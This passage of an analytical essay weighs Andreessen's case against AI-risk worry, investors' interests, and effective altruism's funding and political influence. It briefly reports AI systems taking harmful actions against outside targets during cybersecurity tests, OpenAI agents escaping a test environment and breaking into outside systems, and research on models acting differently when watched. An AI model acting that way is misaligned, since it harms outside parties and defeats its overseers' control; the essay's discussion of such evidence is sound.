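But a reactor does not work around the people trying to shut it down, so the comparison does not show that AI could pursue a harmful goal. A chess program is a better comparison. It has no desires, but it selects moves that lead towards checkmate and finds others when its opponent blocks them. This is all that "having a goal" needs to mean in an argument about AI risk. Developers train AI systems to score well on a measure of success that may differ from what they want. Point Nine calls the resulting challenge of making an AI's goals match people's own the "alignment problem".

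Andreessen describes AI in terms of behaviour when he discusses its benefits. He promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", and a few pages later he says that AI is only mathematics and code. Jacobs calls this a bait-and-switch. Andreessen could reasonably reply that a machine may act compassionately without feeling anything. But then it may act destructively in the same way, so his comparison with a toaster is not reassuring.

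For AI to kill everyone, a system with a badly chosen goal would also need the ability to overcome human resistance, and people would have to miss or ignore the signs. Andreessen's case is stronger when he disputes those further steps. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his newer argument that both utopians and people who fear catastrophe overestimate how fast change will come because they underestimate how messy a world of eight billion people is. This argument doesn't require AI to lack goals. If he is right about the pace, people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes, although a danger that develops slowly can still be real.

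Andreessen's objection about testing is better than his objection about goals. Developers have no agreed way to measure whether they have entered a danger zone. If a theory makes predictions only about a future superintelligence, people can't test it on existing systems to find out in time whether it is true.

But many of the claims behind the prediction are testable. Researchers can check whether AI models use forbidden means to finish a task, whether they behave differently when given signs that someone is watching, and whether training removes such behaviour or only hides it. Andreessen accepted that such evidence matters when he told Ben Thompson that he would change his mind if an AI behaved deviously on its own initiative.

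In autumn 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that models had taken harmful actions against real outside targets during cybersecurity tests. The reports show that AI systems can pursue a task in seriously harmful ways that their developers did not intend. They do not show that the models wanted to hurt anyone, or that such behaviour would lead to human extinction.

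Andreessen's claim about goals therefore fails. His claim about testing is partly right, and it is a reason to be less confident in forecasts of catastrophe. Neither claim shows that the fear is baseless, and by Lewis's rule he had to show that before attributing the fear to vanity, pay and cults.

### The same test for a16z

Andreessen also has a financial interest in what people believe about AI. His firm led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI three months before he published the essay, and in January 2026 it announced more than $15 billion in new funds for AI and other technology. The firm's page with his April interview also links to announcements of investments in Cognition, which makes AI software that writes code, and in TypeSafe AI. Laws that delayed or restricted AI products could reduce the value of such investments.

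The firm also spends money on politics through Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI and opposes some who want stricter state laws.

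Some critics have used Andreessen's business interests against him. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, describes a16z as one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency and the essay as a new story to fill the void after the crypto collapse. That may explain the essay's timing, but as an argument that the essay is wrong, it is a circumstantial ad hominem. Andreessen may have invested in AI because he already believed in it, just as Dustin Moskovitz may fund AI safety because he already feared the danger.

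The calculation for the paid expert also applies to an investor who says AI is safe. Suppose he would say so with probability 0.9 if there is no risk and 0.8 if there is. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a risk should then lower that estimate to about 9%. If a disinterested expert would say AI is safe with probability 0.8 if there is no risk and 0.2 if there is, hearing it from that expert should instead lower the estimate to about 3%. Andreessen's financial interest in AI is a reason to give little weight to his confidence, but it doesn't affect whether his arguments about evolution, goals and testing are sound.

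Financial interest does not determine what investors believe, either. Point Nine also hopes to profit from AI, yet it takes the danger seriously. Its statement carried little risk for the firm, because it did not endorse any particular law, but it still shows that an investor can welcome AI and worry about it.

Andreessen has a commercial reason to warn about cartels. His firm invests in start-ups and would lose money if expensive rules kept small companies out of the market. He may still be right about what such rules would do. Economists can estimate what a particular bill would cost companies of different sizes without taking his word for it.

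## How effective altruists have answered, from FTX to the Trump administration

Effective altruists had to answer for Bankman-Fried months before Andreessen wrote about him. William MacAskill, who had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give, published a statement on Twitter in November 2022, within days of the bankruptcy. He thought FTX's leaders had probably used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda. If so, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He cited passages in his own book and in colleagues' writings that reject the idea that good ends justify any means. He also conceded that he had regarded warnings about misuse of the movement's ideas as speculative, and that he had probably been wrong.

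This answers the charge that the movement condoned fraud, but does not explain why its leaders had trusted Bankman-Fried. Members soon asked about that on the movement's online forum, including why MacAskill had put him in touch with Elon Musk about investing billions in Twitter.

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) explains that his lawyers had told him to keep quiet. A law firm investigating the affair for Effective Ventures, the charity behind several EA organisations, had also indicated that it might resign if he published. He says that Bankman-Fried expected to make a profit from Twitter that he could later give away. MacAskill was in contact with Musk because Musk had pledged at least half of his enormous fortune to charity.

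The comments under that post show that the movement was still divided. One member, citing twenty years in a multinational company, advised everyone to present effective altruism as another victim of the fraud. Another replied that a group made up mostly of effective altruists had committed it, partly because of the movement's own style of reasoning, and called for a fuller investigation. He also asked why such a small community accounted for more than a tenth of history's largest financial frauds. That statistic means little because it rests on a single fraud, but his point about the reasoning is harder to dismiss. Someone who judges every act by its expected benefit needs a firm rule against stealing, and Bankman-Fried evidently did not have one.

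Four years later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported that Manifund, which raises money for EA projects, had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, despite considerable protest. Hiring someone who pleaded guilty does not endorse her crime, but it makes the movement's distance from FTX harder to explain to outsiders.

### Replies to the essay, and funders on their grants

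Three members also responded to Andreessen's essay on the forum in 2023, though none of them discussed the donors. One complained of "underhanded insults", thought the comparison with millenarian cults was poor, and hoped to debate him. Another argued that Andreessen groups AI with technologies that turned out to be safe, and so assumes what he needs to prove. A third thought that both the risks and the benefits of AI were overblown. In response to Andreessen's hope that AI advisers would make wars less bloody, he argued that armies win wars largely by killing the enemy, which AI would help them do more accurately.

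After David Sacks attacked Open Philanthropy, the main donor, in November 2025, a spokesperson answered the charge about money. The spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human life, and that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks. The organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. This reasonably answers the accusation of hostility to technology, but it does not address how much influence the grants buy.

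Luke Muehlhauser, who has led the organisation's grants for AI governance and policy, says that since 2010 his own assessment of the arguments has led him to think superintelligence would probably kill or disempower everyone if anyone built it under conditions like today's. He is less sure when he takes other people's opinions into account. If he remembers correctly, he reached this view six years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, so his job there cannot explain it.

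He also thinks public argument is only a small part of the work. He credits most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies, to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. This makes the grants look less like a propaganda campaign, but it will do little to reassure people who object to behind-the-scenes influence.

In late 2024 Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He said his team recommended such projects to other donors, and good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic on the forum answered that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and guessed that applicants who criticised Moskovitz in public could lose a grant. Muehlhauser disputed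 the percentage. Even on his account, one couple's preferences affect which organisations can easily raise money, and therefore which arguments about AI get developed.

### The charge reaches Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The headline described a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" that had taken over Washington. The report is the best evidence that the money reached government. A senator who takes advice from a fellow should know who pays the fellow's salary, even if the advice is good. Muehlhauser has pointed out that Horizon fellows regularly work with Republicans, which answers a charge of party bias but not the concern that a donor's priorities influence who gets hired.

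Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary on the story, concluded that the network would lead to policies that favoured Silicon Valley. Sacks later accused the same donors of paying for a scare that threatened the industry. A law that helped the largest companies and hurt the rest would fit both accusations.

By September 2026 the administration was attacking effective altruism. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that "sanctimonious rhetoric" was being used to strong-arm the military, and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini interpret these attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They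 add that the movement is an easy target, since 70% of respondents to its 2024 survey lean left. The slogan is guilt by association, because it contains no claim about what AI can do.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, offers more of an argument in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). He calls effective altruism the "unseen force" behind the safety debate and compares its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and forces everyone else to comply. He has a point about democracy, because even if AI is dangerous, a few donors and their experts have no right to decide alone what to do about it. But unlike Lenin's party, which seized power, people on grants have to persuade Congress like any other lobby.

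Many effective altruists have stopped using the name. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who now say only that they work on AI safety, because they want far larger alliances than a niche philosophy could attract. The post calls this dangerous. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* recommends that the movement keep its identity and take on more of the problems advanced AI will bring, such as mass persuasion and the concentration of power. Dropping the label protects people from the Pentagon's slogan, but it also gives critics like Sankar a better reason to call the movement's influence unseen.

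### Coxon's resignation and an open letter

Early that September, during the administration's campaign, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He publicly accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that 100 million people saw his posts.

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the suspicion that followed. Parker Thayer, a researcher, noticed that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread the posts within minutes, and that many of these people shared funders with one another and with the AI companies. He saw this as the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Musk, himself an early donor to AI safety, called it a "psy op" that somebody had been preparing for a long time. Quick sharing is weak evidence of a plan,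 because people who already agree and follow one another would share such posts quickly anyway. Messages arranging the campaign beforehand would be much better evidence.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, looks into Coxon's past instead. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and long-standing critic of effective altruism's views on AI. He reports that in 2021, before working on advanced AI, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two EA funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures. Goertzel takes the sum from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, and admits the exact figure is "online gossip", since the records no longer seem to be public.

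If Goertzel is right, Coxon was not a neutral programmer frightened by his work, and readers who saw him that way should give his resignation less weight. But a scholarship four years earlier gave him no financial reason to resign. According to press accounts Goertzel summarises, Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which would have made his warning expensive. Goertzel himself thinks the fear is sincere.

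*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also has ties to the movement, having worked at MIRI, which Open Philanthropy funded. But agreeing with Coxon was awkward for him too, because he still worked for the company he was criticising.

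In October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, extended the accusation to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. The letter appeared in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown.

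The article's best evidence concerns two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director of Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of Encode's backers. These ties are real, and readers of the letter have good reason to want to know about them.

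Other links are much weaker. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund closed more than a year before Hedley joined. Wang also holds against Steven Adler, another leader of Guidelight, his work at the Roots of Progress Institute, an organisation that promotes technological progress. The same method could connect the newspaper to AI safety, since its co-founder Peter Thiel was once MIRI's most important donor.

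The letter publicly named both nonprofits as its organisational supporters, which counts against the claim that the operation was covert. The organisers may well have used OpenAI's disclosure to publicise a view they already held, as campaigners of all kinds do. But that would not show that they manufactured the opinions of 1,300 people whose employers had good reason to prefer silence.

### Did the money produce the worry?

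According to Roytburg, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

The gap between Chinese and American respondents is not enough to establish a cause, because the two countries differ in far more than their exposure to EA grants. Chinese respondents have lived through decades of rapid growth, and their government controls the press and promotes AI. Americans may fear for their jobs or distrust technology companies. Any of these differences could produce a gap even without the grants. To isolate the effect of the money, a researcher would need to compare similar people who did and did not encounter the funded messages, ideally by assigning the messages at random.

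Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two percentages, from a survey by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The question did not mention extinction, so a respondent worried about cheating at school could answer no. The index also reports that the American figure had risen by four points since 2022, a period when donors were paying for more and more AI safety work. It might have risen faster without their funding, but Sacks's explanation would lead one to expect a fall.

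There was also not enough money for a mass advertising campaign. A billion dollars over ten years comes to about 30 cents per American per year, and much of it paid for research. Donors can get more influence for their money by concentrating on officials and journalists, so Politico's report is better evidence for Sacks's case than his poll is.

Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than the catastrophe the billionaires talk about. But in a 2026 Politico poll cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, which makes his claim harder to maintain. People can see that risk and still worry more about their jobs, but the fear of catastrophe is no longer confined to a subculture. A one-time poll cannot show whether donors, news about AI or company leaders' warnings spread that fear.

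Warnings about losing control of machines predate effective altruism by about half a century. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers did not really want.

Among living researchers, Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example of someone whose worry about AI did not depend on EA funding. He spent his career at universities and Google, and has no publicly known grant from EA donors. In 2023 he signed a short statement about extinction organised by the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, so EA money did help publicise his view.

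Other famous researchers are weaker examples because Open Philanthropy has funded work at their institutions. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, became publicly alarmed in 2023, but Open Philanthropy had supported safety research at his Montreal institute since 2017 and later helped fund his nonprofit, LawZero. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, runs a centre at Berkeley that Open Philanthropy helped start in 2016. He was already warning about AI by 2014, so he attracted the funding because of his concern. Donors look for people who share their concerns, so a list of worried grantees would look much the same whether or not the grants had changed anyone's mind.

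The funding did not create the fear of AI, then, but it probably brought more staff, more research and a more consistent vocabulary. Venkatesh Rao, a writer with many friends in the movement, makes a criticism in *EA Safety* (2026) that fits this evidence better than Sacks's. He considers the movement's stated aims mostly good, but objects that its members put careful percentages on their uncertainty within a model and rarely doubt the model itself, including its assumptions about what is valuable and who should set priorities. As their influence over AI grows, he wants other institutions to act as a check on it.

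### The opposite charge: too close to the companies

Critics on the left, and some people who want to stop AI development, accuse the movement of helping the industry. Timnit Gebru, who studies the present harms of AI, made this charge a month after FTX collapsed. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she wrote that the ideology was creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

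The charge has gained substance since then. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its public offering to bring the movement billions of dollars. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked among existential risk researchers, also calls the movement a cult. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic because, according to Ough, they wanted to help steer a company that presented itself as a more responsible alternative to OpenAI.

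People also move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He had led the team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, including those about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how bad it might be. A safety-minded company should want to hire someone like him, but his move also means that one of the people best qualified to judge Anthropic from outside now works there.

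The most careful version of the charge came from within the movement, in a 2026 forum post about the wealth of Anthropic's staff. The company's founders have pledged 80% of their fortunes to charity, and many employees are likely to give to AI safety. Some of that money could go to organisations that test Anthropic's models or propose rules for the company. The post compares this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs good, but the institute would find it harder to report that a drug did not work.

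The post predicts that, if its argument is right, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. It says the argument will have been wrong if other sources supply more than half of the funding and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. It also lists developments that could prevent the problem, such as growing government funding and grants from foundations outside the movement. One reader objected that Anthropic was not trapped by competition and had freely chosen to make things worse.

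Muehlhauser has partly answered the charge of closeness by publishing a list of staff and grantees who criticise AI companies. He corrected the list after two of the people on it turned out to be journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded. The list shows that taking Moskovitz's money does not prevent criticism, but not whether the criticism would continue if most of the money came from Anthropic's staff.

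Anyone who calls Andreessen's remarks about donors a fallacy has to apply the same standard to Anthropic. Adelstein's reply about wealthy believers also applies to the company's beneficiaries. A safety test is no less sound because Anthropic employees paid for it. Likewise, Torres's remark that Anthropic is an EA organisation is no reason to reject what its researchers say about AI.

The forum post passes this test because it predicts only that safety groups will be less likely to publish findings that hurt their donors, and does not infer that the groups are wrong. Outsiders cannot check unpublished findings. Andreessen's suspicion of people "paid to be doomers" deserves to be taken just as seriously when he uses it to ask which evidence against the danger has gone unfunded. Effective altruists who take the conflict of interest at Anthropic seriously but dismiss every question about Open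 Philanthropy's grants apply a double standard.
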